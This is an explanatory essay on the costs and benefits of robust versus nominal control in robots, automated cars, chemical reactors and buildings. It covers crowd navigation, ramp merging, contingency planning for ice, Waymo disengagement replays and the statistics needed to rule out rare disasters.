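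The robot would also avoid freezing if it assumed that everyone would make way for it, but Trautman rejects this assumption as dangerous. If a person keeps walking straight ahead, the joint model counts this as evidence that they won't make way, and the robot goes around them.

### A test in a university cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested these ideas in a busy cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology during lunch. A wheeled robot about as tall as a child had to cross six metres of the room, wearing a sun hat so that people would notice it. The team collected 488 runs over about three months.

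An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision. The team counted these runs as unsafe, so the figures include standoffs as well as near-collisions. The last column of the table shows the figures recalculated as if every planner had faced the same mix of crowd densities as the non-cooperative planner.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, same mix of densities |
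|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one known goal per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, several possible goals | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman and colleagues report that the non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. But the non-cooperative planner faced dense crowds more often, with 46% of its runs in the four densest ranges, compared with 19% for the cooperative planner. At equal densities, the ratio is about two. This estimate is rough because the cooperative planner had only five runs in the two densest ranges, all of them unsafe.

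The non-cooperative planner's caution reduced the robot's performance and also made it less safe. To avoid the crowd, the robot crept along the walls, where it couldn't move precisely enough to prevent collisions.

A simpler planner did trade time for safety. It drove straight toward the goal, predicted people's movements half a second ahead, and chose the highest speed that kept the risk of collision low. It had no unsafe runs, but it slowed sharply as the crowd grew denser and stopped moving forward above 0.55 people per square metre. The best cooperative planner was nearly as fast as human operators at most densities, but about a fifth of its runs were unsafe.

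Six people also steered the robot by remote control, for a total of 85 runs, and never needed an emergency stop. They outperformed the autonomous planners at all densities, so a planner with human-like judgement could have avoided the simple planner's long waits without being less safe.

Another approach is to keep the robot away from places where it might freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will leave the robot no way out and steers it around that zone. The paper reports that, in difficult scenarios, the robot froze over 80% less than with earlier methods and had success rates up to 50% higher.

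### Merging and turning

The same mechanism can stop a car on a motorway ramp. Suppose two cars on the motorway are 50 metres apart and travelling at the same speed. A robust planner may have to allow for the front car braking and the rear car accelerating, both at 2 metres per second squared. In that worst case, the gap after t seconds is 50 − 2t² metres, which is 18 metres after four seconds and zero after five. The planner therefore rules out a five-second merge into this gap or any later gap of the same size.

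At an unprotected turn, a car must cross oncoming traffic without a signal to stop it. An oncoming car 100 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second will arrive in 6.7 seconds if it keeps its speed, but in 5 seconds if it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. If the turn takes six seconds, a controller that assumes constant speed can go, while a robust controller that plans for the acceleration must wait, and will wait indefinitely if cars keep arriving with this spacing.

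Drivers also respond to each other. The driver behind a gap may slow down to let another car in, and a planner that doesn't model this will wait for a larger gap than it needs.

*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) compares predictive controllers on a simulated one-lane ramp merge with one other car. They include a robust min-max controller and branch controllers, which use scenario trees whose branches are possible actions by the other driver.

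| Controller | Assumption about the other driver | Time to complete | Merges ahead of the other car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Takes the worst possible action | 5.85 s | 1.0% |
| Non-reactive branch | Continues roughly as now | 5.22 s | 4.6% |
| Reactive branch | Yields or speeds up as the merging car approaches | 4.93 s | 24.6% |
| Explicit dual | Same, but the controller also tests which type the driver is | 4.62 s | 47.3% |

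The dual controller's objective includes a reward for gaining information. The controller moves closer to the other car, detects whether its driver yields, and updates its estimate of the driver's type.

The robust controller took 1.23 seconds (27%) longer than the dual one. About half of that difference disappears when the controller stops planning for the worst case, even though it still ignores the other driver's reactions. Modelling those reactions saves another 0.29 seconds, and testing the driver saves 0.31 more. In this merge, overly wide predictions and the failure to account for cooperation therefore contributed about equally to the delay.

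These savings may be smaller on a real road because the simulated driver was always either cautious or aggressive, and the reactive controllers used models of the same two types. Real drivers can hesitate, change their minds or fail to see the merging car. Merging ahead of someone who was expected to yield is also more dangerous than waiting, so the controllers should be compared on safety as well as travel time.

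Strong interactions are fairly rare in traffic, so Qi and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose a controller for each situation. It uses a basic controller most of the time and the most capable one in critical moments. They report that this substantially improved overall performance and greatly reduced computation.

### How long can a car keep its options open?

A branching planner has to set how long its plans stay identical. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of such methods, describes a shared trunk that the car carries out immediately and separate tails that serve as safe alternatives.

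A trunk that covers the whole plan gives the car the same plan for all predictions, as in min-max control. If the trunk is too short, the plan branches on the other driver's intentions before the car has had time to observe them.

In *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025) calculate the longest trunk that still leaves the car a feasible way to follow every tail. In their test of 100 random merges, a robust controller that used one plan for all scenarios was overly conservative and abandoned many of the merges.

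Limited computing power can also make a branching planner cautious. Bouzidi and colleagues first compute a driving corridor for each prediction, the stretch of road the car can safely use at each moment. They then merge similar corridors to keep the number of branches small. A merged corridor contains only the road that is safe under all the predictions it covers, so it is narrower than any of the originals. The user sets how similar corridors must be to be merged. A looser setting reduces computation but makes the car more conservative, so a faster computer could recover some of the lost performance.

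### Preparing for ice without driving as if on ice

Contingency planning can also protect against a change in the road surface. Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, tested this with an automated Volkswagen GTI on a left turn that was covered in snow but might have been icy. They set the friction coefficient to 0.25 for snow and 0.10 for ice.

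A controller that had to keep its grip on ice could drive the same path at only 63% of the speed that snow allows, by the same square-root rule as for racing drones.

Alsterda and colleagues left the speed unchanged and adjusted the path. At every step, their controller calculates two plans of about 12 seconds each, one for snow and one for ice. The snow plan should follow the centre of the lane smoothly. The ice plan mainly has to keep the car stable and on the road, with almost no regard for comfort or for the lane centre. Both plans must begin with the same steering command:

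$$u_0^{\text{snow}} = u_0^{\text{ice}}$$

The car therefore drives as if on snow, but only in ways from which it could still handle ice.

On the snowy turn, an ordinary predictive controller kept close to the lane centre. The contingency controller swung wide and steered in early, which makes the curve gentler. There was no ice, so the detour proved unnecessary. On a turn with polished ice, the ordinary controller followed the lane centre onto the ice, lost control and slid through the road boundary. The contingency controller went only 20 centimetres over the edge.

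The nominal loss here was a small deviation from the lane centre. The car lost no speed, because a separate program had fixed the speed in advance. The experiment therefore can't show how much time the method would save compared with slowing down, and Alsterda and colleagues concede that slowing down may have been the simplest solution. The protection was also incomplete, because the controller's simplified tyre model sometimes overestimated the grip on the ice.

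Calculating both plans took 11 milliseconds on average, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary controller. The method suits dangers that engineers can identify in advance, but preparing for ten emergencies would take longer, and the plans might restrict each other.

### Cautious racing with a better model

A cautious controller can beat a nominal one if it also has a more accurate model. In *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars*, Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger (2017) simulated a car whose true parameters differed from the nominal model's by up to 15%. After one lap with the nominal controller, they used the recorded data to learn a correction to the model, along with an estimate of the correction's uncertainty. The cautious controller keeps the car further from the edge of the track where that uncertainty is large.

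The table gives averages over 200 simulated laps with random disturbances. The last column measures how far the cars went off the track, with large excursions counting more.

| Controller | Lap time | Track violation |
|---|---|---|
| True model | 8.76 s | 2.88 |
| Nominal model | 9.55 s | 65.11 |
| Cautious, full correction | 8.80 s | 0.68 |
| Cautious, simplified correction | 8.90 s | 1.20 |

The nominal figures leave out eight runs in which the car lost the track completely, so they flatter that controller.

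The cautious controller was 8% faster than the nominal one, mostly because of its learned correction, so the controller with the true model is a better baseline for measuring how much caution slows the car. Compared with that baseline, the cautious controller lost 0.04 seconds per lap, or 0.5%, and left the track much less. The simplified version lost 1.6%, mostly because of the simplification. It was necessary because the full correction took about 100 milliseconds to compute and the car needed a new command every 30 milliseconds.

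The small loss also reflects a mild level of caution. If the track extends a distance r to each side of its centre line, the planned path may use only

$$r - \sqrt{\chi^2 \lambda}$$

where λ is the largest variance of the predicted position and χ² sets the required safety. Hewing and colleagues set χ² to 1, which guarantees only about a 39% probability of staying on the track under the assumed distribution. They also applied the margin to only the first half of each plan. A 95% guarantee would need a margin almost two and a half times as wide, and would probably slow the car more.

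*Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017) reports a similar experiment with physical miniature cars. Over 20 laps each, the nominal controller averaged 10.32 seconds per lap and the cautious one 9.61. Their best laps were closer, at 9.65 and 9.27 seconds. The nominal controller often reached higher top speeds but then had trouble braking for slow corners. It also missed its 20-millisecond computing deadline in almost a quarter of steps, while the cautious controller nearly always met it. The cautious controller's better model, safety margin and more timely commands could all have contributed to its faster laps.

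### Randomized training and top speed

Training can make learned navigation policies cautious, as it did with some walking robots. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *NeuronsGym*, tested this on a small wheeled robot that had to visit five targets in a 5 by 8 metre arena. They trained one policy with the simulator's default settings and another with domain randomization of friction, mass, motor behaviour, delays and sensor noise.

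The table compares them at three levels of difficulty, with the default policy first in each cell. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. The last column gives the share of the distance the real robot covered without touching anything.

| Level | Speed, simulated | Path efficiency, simulated | Speed, real | Path efficiency, real | Collision-free, real |
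|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 / 1.16 m/s | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.99 m/s | 0.83 / 0.79 | 51% / 75% |
| 2 | 0.92 / 0.97 m/s | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.88 m/s | 0.65 / 0.84 | 49% / 58% |
| 3 | 1.04 / 1.13 m/s | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.86 / 0.97 m/s | 0.64 / 0.85 | 59% / 63% |

The randomized policy drove faster at every level, but in simulation it took longer routes. Multiplying speed by path efficiency gives a rough measure of progress toward the targets. By this measure, the randomized policy was between 4% slower and 3% faster in simulation, so its nominal loss was close to zero. On the real robot, it was about 1% faster at the first level, 35% at the second and 50% at the third. These percentages are very uncertain because Li and colleagues ran only two trials per level.

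Raising the real robot's maximum speed made its routes less efficient and collisions more common with almost every training method. At higher speeds, the wheels slip more, the motors operate outside the range that the simulator models well, and the robot travels further before a delayed command takes effect. A lower speed limit can therefore offer protection by itself.

The evidence on whether randomization helps at higher speeds is inconsistent. Li and colleagues write in one passage that speed had no significant effect on the randomized policy's path efficiency in simulation, but in another they describe a severe decrease.

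### Hesitation on public roads

The merging results above come from simulations, so they don't measure how often automated cars freeze in traffic. Counting the times that cars hesitate or block a lane wouldn't be enough to measure the loss from robust control either, because an observer on the street can't tell why a car stopped. Its planner may be allowing for extreme behaviour by other drivers, its sensors may be reporting an obstacle that isn't there, it may have lost its position on the map, or its rules may require it to wait for remote help.

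Rear-end collisions are just as hard to interpret. A car that brakes for an unlikely danger ahead may cause a collision with the car behind it, particularly if its planner accounts only for the traffic in front. But cars in dense traffic get hit from behind for many other reasons. Investigators would need to compare these collisions with those of human drivers on the same roads, and check what made the planner brake, before attributing them to caution.

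An operator could measure the effect by changing a single assumption. In the turning example, the planner expected oncoming cars to accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. Reducing this to 0.5 would raise the earliest arrival time from 5 to just over 6 seconds and allow the six-second turn. The operator could then run both settings on the same routes and compare waiting times, hard braking and collisions. If the operator updated the perception software in the same release, it couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from less caution.

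## How often was the protection needed?

Robust control improves average performance only if the disturbances it guards against occur more often than the break-even frequency. In most studies, the researchers choose which disturbances to test and don't report how often these occur in use, so the real frequency has to come from other evidence.

The most direct test is to run the nominal controller under normal operating conditions and count its failures. This is easy in a simulator but may be too dangerous in a chemical plant or on a road. In those cases, engineers can measure how far real conditions differ from the model, or simulate what would have happened without the protection. They can also count how often the robust controller fails, but a low count could mean either that the protection worked or that it was rarely needed.

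### Permitted and observed violations

Some controllers have a permitted failure rate, for instance 3% of runs. Tests by Gracia and colleagues show why a controller that fails much less often than its permitted rate is not necessarily too cautious.

Each of their reactor runs, described earlier, had a score for how badly the reactor exceeded its limits. For each back-off, they took the fifth-worst score in 1,156 runs as a threshold and guaranteed that at most 3% of future runs would exceed it. They then checked each controller in 1,000 new runs.

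| Back-off (temperature, concentration, production) | Permitted above threshold | Observed above threshold | New runs with any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| 0 °C, 0 mol/l, 10 mol/h | 3% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 1.5 °C, 0.08 mol/l, 20 mol/h | 3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 3 °C, 0.08 mol/l, 20 mol/h | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The observed rates are 6 to 30 times lower than the permitted one, mainly because of the statistical method. On average, about 0.4% of new runs should exceed the fifth-worst of 1,156 scores. The guarantee is much looser because it had to hold with 99.9999% confidence for two performance measures and 54 candidate controllers. For one controller and one measure, the same runs would support a limit of about 0.8% with 95% confidence. Excessive back-off can't explain the gap, which is also large for the controller that has no back-off.

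The last column is more useful for judging whether the back-off was needed. Without the back-off, the reactor violated at least one limit in 37 of 1,000 runs, or 3.7%. The setting that Gracia and colleagues chose, in the third row, reduced this share to 0.4%, so it prevented violations in roughly 3.3% of runs. The back-off is worthwhile if the damage from a run with a violation is more than about 30 times the average loss per run from the back-off. If the back-off loses $10 per run, for example, a run with a violation would have to cost more than about $300.

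The frequency of violations depends on the test, because each two-hour run included a sudden change of target. A plant that changes targets once a week might have fewer violations per hour.

A robust controller that never exceeds a limit may have more back-off than it needs, or it may not have run long enough to exceed the limit. Peak values help distinguish these cases. Suppose two reactors have setpoints 3 K below their temperature limits, and neither exceeds its limit in 50 runs. If the first never comes closer than 2.8 K, disturbances have used only 0.2 K of its back-off, and engineers can probably reduce the back-off. If the second comes within 0.1 K, a slightly larger disturbance would have caused a violation.

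### Why nominal controllers often cope

Nominal MPC replans from new measurements before every step, so it corrects many errors that it didn't predict. In the reactor example used for tube MPC, corrections that removed half of any deviation each hour kept the temperature within 2 K of its path. Replanning can have the same effect, even though the nominal controller has no information about the disturbances. A robust controller adds no safety if the target is 5 K below the limit, but even a small disturbance can cause a violation if the target is at the limit.

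Control theorists call this property inherent robustness, and have proved that nominal MPC has it under certain conditions when disturbances are small enough. However, the largest disturbance the proof allows may be very small, and hard to calculate for a real plant. A large disturbance can also leave the plant in a state from which no plan satisfies all the limits, so the controller has no command to send.

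Gracia and colleagues avoid this second problem with soft constraints, which let a plan exceed most limits at a penalty. Their controller also estimates persistent disturbances from the difference between predicted and measured outputs, and adjusts its targets to compensate. Both features protect it even without back-off, so a basic nominal controller, which lacks them, might have violated the limits in more than 3.7% of runs.

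Learned policies also react to new observations at every step, so some may not need robust training. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah doesn't need training for the worst case because it is naturally balanced, and note that Moskovitz and colleagues observed similar results in 2021.

But HalfCheetah did need some preparation for the range of bodies and floors, because ordinary TD3 had a much lower average return across them than domain randomization. Even the narrower claim about worst-case training is doubtful, since M2TD3 with the slower adversary had a better worst-case return than domain randomization.

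### How wrong must a model be before robust control wins?

In *Handling Model Uncertainty in Model Predictive Control for Energy Efficient Buildings*, Maasoumy, Razmara and colleagues (2014) measured how the best choice of controller for a heated room changes as the model gets worse. They calibrated a model with temperatures from a real building and simulated three controllers. The rule-based controller fully opens a warm-air damper for an hour whenever the room needs heat. The nominal and robust predictive controllers plan 24 hours ahead, limiting airflow while trying to keep the room between 20 and 22 °C during occupied hours. The robust one plans for every model error up to a given bound.

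They expressed this bound as a percentage of the largest outside influence on the room. The nominal controller had the best combined score for energy use and comfort with errors of up to 30%, the robust controller between 30% and 67%, and the rule-based controller above 67%.

The nominal controller kept the room perfectly comfortable only up to a model error of 20%, while the robust one did so up to 75%. But at 75%, the robust controller used about three times as much energy as the nominal one. The rule-based controller doesn't use the model, so the error didn't affect its results. At best, the nominal controller used 36% less energy than the rule-based one, and the robust controller used 30% less. Once the error exceeded about 34%, the robust controller used more energy than the rule-based one.

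It still won at errors of up to 67% because of how the score weighs comfort. With D as the day's discomfort in degree-hours and E as the energy used, the score is proportional to

$$\frac{0.5 - D}{E}$$

One degree-hour is one degree outside the comfort range for one hour. The rule-based controller had a discomfort of 0.25 degree-hours per day, so a robust controller with no discomfort could use almost twice as much energy and still score higher. If the formula allowed 1 degree-hour instead of 0.5, the robust controller could use only a third more energy. An owner who doesn't mind that much discomfort would prefer the rule-based controller once the error passed about 34%, which would leave little or no range of errors in which robust control is the best choice.

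Maasoumy and colleagues also developed a model that continually updates its parameters from measured temperatures. They expect its error to be very small, within the range where nominal control does best. With such a model, robust protection would be useful mainly when conditions change faster than the model can adapt.

Simple rules performed well when errors were large, which fits other experience with buildings. Cigler, Široký and colleagues write in *On the Selection of the Most Appropriate MPC Problem Formulation for Buildings* that predictive control can use 15% to 30% less energy than conventional control. They also note several reports in which it did worse than a well-tuned conventional controller.

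### Are real conditions as severe as the tests?

In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues varied eight factors in simulation, most of them at four levels of severity, and compared some of these conditions with logs from a real two-armed robot. The robot's task is to insert a battery into a computer mouse, and a model controls it by turning camera images and joint positions into movements. The logs showed a delay of 83 milliseconds before commands took effect and errors of 0.020 radians in the commands, both of which correspond to the second level of severity.

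For delay and command noise, the mildest test was therefore easier than ordinary use, and the two most severe tests were harder. A policy that handles only the first level is not ready for this robot, but failing at the fourth level may never matter in practice. The experiment doesn't show how often a robust policy would have done better on the hardware, because Chen and colleagues tested only one model on this task.

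The second level won't be typical of every robot, because each factor has its own scale. Chen and colleagues tested delays of up to 80 milliseconds for the G1 humanoid and 67 milliseconds for the drawer-opening arm, both shorter than the measured 83 milliseconds. With delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds, the two G1 policies with the highest returns stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes. If a real G1 has such delays, it needs protection against them nearly all the time. The benchmark can't show whether it does, because its training ranges come from another humanoid project rather than from measurements of the G1.

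Some test ranges are far wider than any plausible modelling error. In one combined test, Chen and colleagues multiply the link masses of a simulated pushing arm by factors from 0.03 to 32, so a policy's failure in that test is weak evidence that a real arm needs more protection.

Measurements on the other robots described earlier show that the need for protection varies. The policy for the four-legged Laikago was trained without randomization but tolerated much larger errors in mass and delay than the robot usually had, so more protection against these two errors would rarely have helped. The largest errors for the drone that won the Abu Dhabi race exceeded 30%, so training on a range of 10% or 20% would not have covered them.

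For the 5-inch racing drone, 10% randomization had a break-even frequency of about 10%, and the nominal policy failed in every real flight. But those flights all used the same drone, policy and measured parameters, so they count as roughly one observation of whether a carefully measured model is wrong. The 3-inch drone provides a second. If fewer than 22% of such models were seriously wrong, the chance of both being wrong would be below 5%. So even this small sample favours randomization, although both models came from the same laboratory and may share the same kind of error.

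### Replaying interventions on the road

When a protective action changes what happens, nobody can observe the alternative. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, estimated it by simulation. Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, had trained drivers in most of its cars at the time. These drivers could take over from the software, which Schwall and colleagues call a disengagement. For each one, they reconstructed what the car would have done:

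1. Start the simulation with the car's position, speed and sensor data from just before the takeover.
2. Run the software version that the car was using, and calculate its path over the next few seconds.
3. Check whether this path overlaps with the recorded paths of other road users.
4. If it does, replace the other person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
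5. Count a contact if the simulated paths still meet.

The fourth step prevents false alarms. Suppose the software starts to slow down for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross, and the safety driver takes over and keeps going. In a simple replay, the car behind might hit the slower Waymo car, because the driver behind had no reason to brake during the recorded drive. If the Waymo car had actually slowed down, that driver would probably have slowed down too.

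The data cover 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019 and 65,000 miles without them in 2019 and 2020. The vehicles made 18 actual contacts, and the simulations added 29 that the safety drivers had apparently prevented.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

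Without the safety drivers, there would have been about 2.6 times as many contacts. The drivers prevented five of the eight most severe ones, in which an airbag would deploy. Most of the contacts they prevented were at junctions or during lane changes. In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which a safety driver can do little to avoid.

Yet very few takeovers prevented a contact. According to Schwall and colleagues, more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. The 29 simulated contacts therefore imply more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles on average. Only a tiny fraction of these were for safety reasons, so the share of safety-related takeovers that prevented a contact was higher, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

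If fewer than one takeover in 1,000 is needed, taking over this readily breaks even only if preventing a contact is worth at least 1,000 times the loss from an unnecessary takeover. If an unnecessary takeover delays the trip by 30 seconds, preventing a contact must be worth more than about eight hours of delay. Avoiding a minor collision would often be worth that much, and avoiding a serious injury would be worth far more.

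The replays use a single predicted response for each other road user, although an attentive driver and a distracted one would react differently. They also count only contacts, not other harm such as a blocked lane.

Developers could test a robust controller in the same way as a safety driver. They would record every moment when a robust planner brakes and a nominal planner would not, then simulate the nominal plan. The share of simulations that end in a collision would estimate how often the caution was needed.

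Waymo's newer record comes from cars without safety drivers, which Waymo reports drove 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that, over the more than 220 million miles driven through March, these cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes. This is strong evidence that the current software no longer needs a safety driver to be safer than human drivers on its pre-mapped urban roads. It doesn't show how often the software's own caution was necessary, because the cars were compared with human drivers, not with a less cautious version of the software.

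### Disasters too rare to count

A controller can have a perfect record and still have a substantial risk of disaster. If the probability of a disaster is p in each independent trial, the probability of seeing none in N trials is (1 − p)^N. To rule out a probability of p or higher with confidence 1 − δ, engineers need enough event-free trials that

$$(1-p)^N \le \delta, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

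For 95% confidence, this is about 3/p.

| Probability to rule out | Event-free trials, 95% confidence | Event-free trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

If one disaster does occur, the number of trials needed for 95% confidence rises by about 58%.

Many of the failure-free records in robustness studies cover far too few runs to rule out a small risk. Ahmed and colleagues' safer bioreactor set point had no wash-outs in ten simulated runs, but the true rate could be as high as 26%. The people who steered the cafeteria robot by remote control needed no emergency stops in 85 runs, so their true rate could be as high as 3.5%. Those 85 runs are still enough to distinguish them from the best autonomous planner, which was unsafe in 19% of its runs.

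The same calculation works for miles. None of the contacts that Schwall and colleagues counted or simulated would be expected to cause severe injuries, but 6.2 million miles without a severe contact can't rule out one every 2 million miles. A kind of accident that never happened in 271.3 million miles could still happen once every 91 million. Both limits assume that all the miles tested the same system, but developers regularly change their software.

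If one disaster does a million times as much damage as a robust controller loses per run, protection breaks even when it prevents about one disaster per million runs. To show with 95% confidence that the nominal controller's risk is below this level, engineers would need 3 million runs without a disaster, which would take one plant almost 700 years at two hours per run.

These runs must also use the nominal controller. If the robust controller has a clean record, it may have prevented many disasters or none.

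Engineers can get a useful estimate sooner by estimating separately how often a disturbance occurs and how often it causes a failure. Suppose weather and traffic records show that one trip in 1,000 includes an icy turn, and that a nominal controller leaves the road in 20 of 100 tests on ice. The estimated risk is then one failure in 5,000 trips. Ruling out a risk that high through ordinary driving would take about 15,000 trips without a failure. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the test ice matches the ice on real roads, and engineers need a separate calculation for every other danger they can identify.
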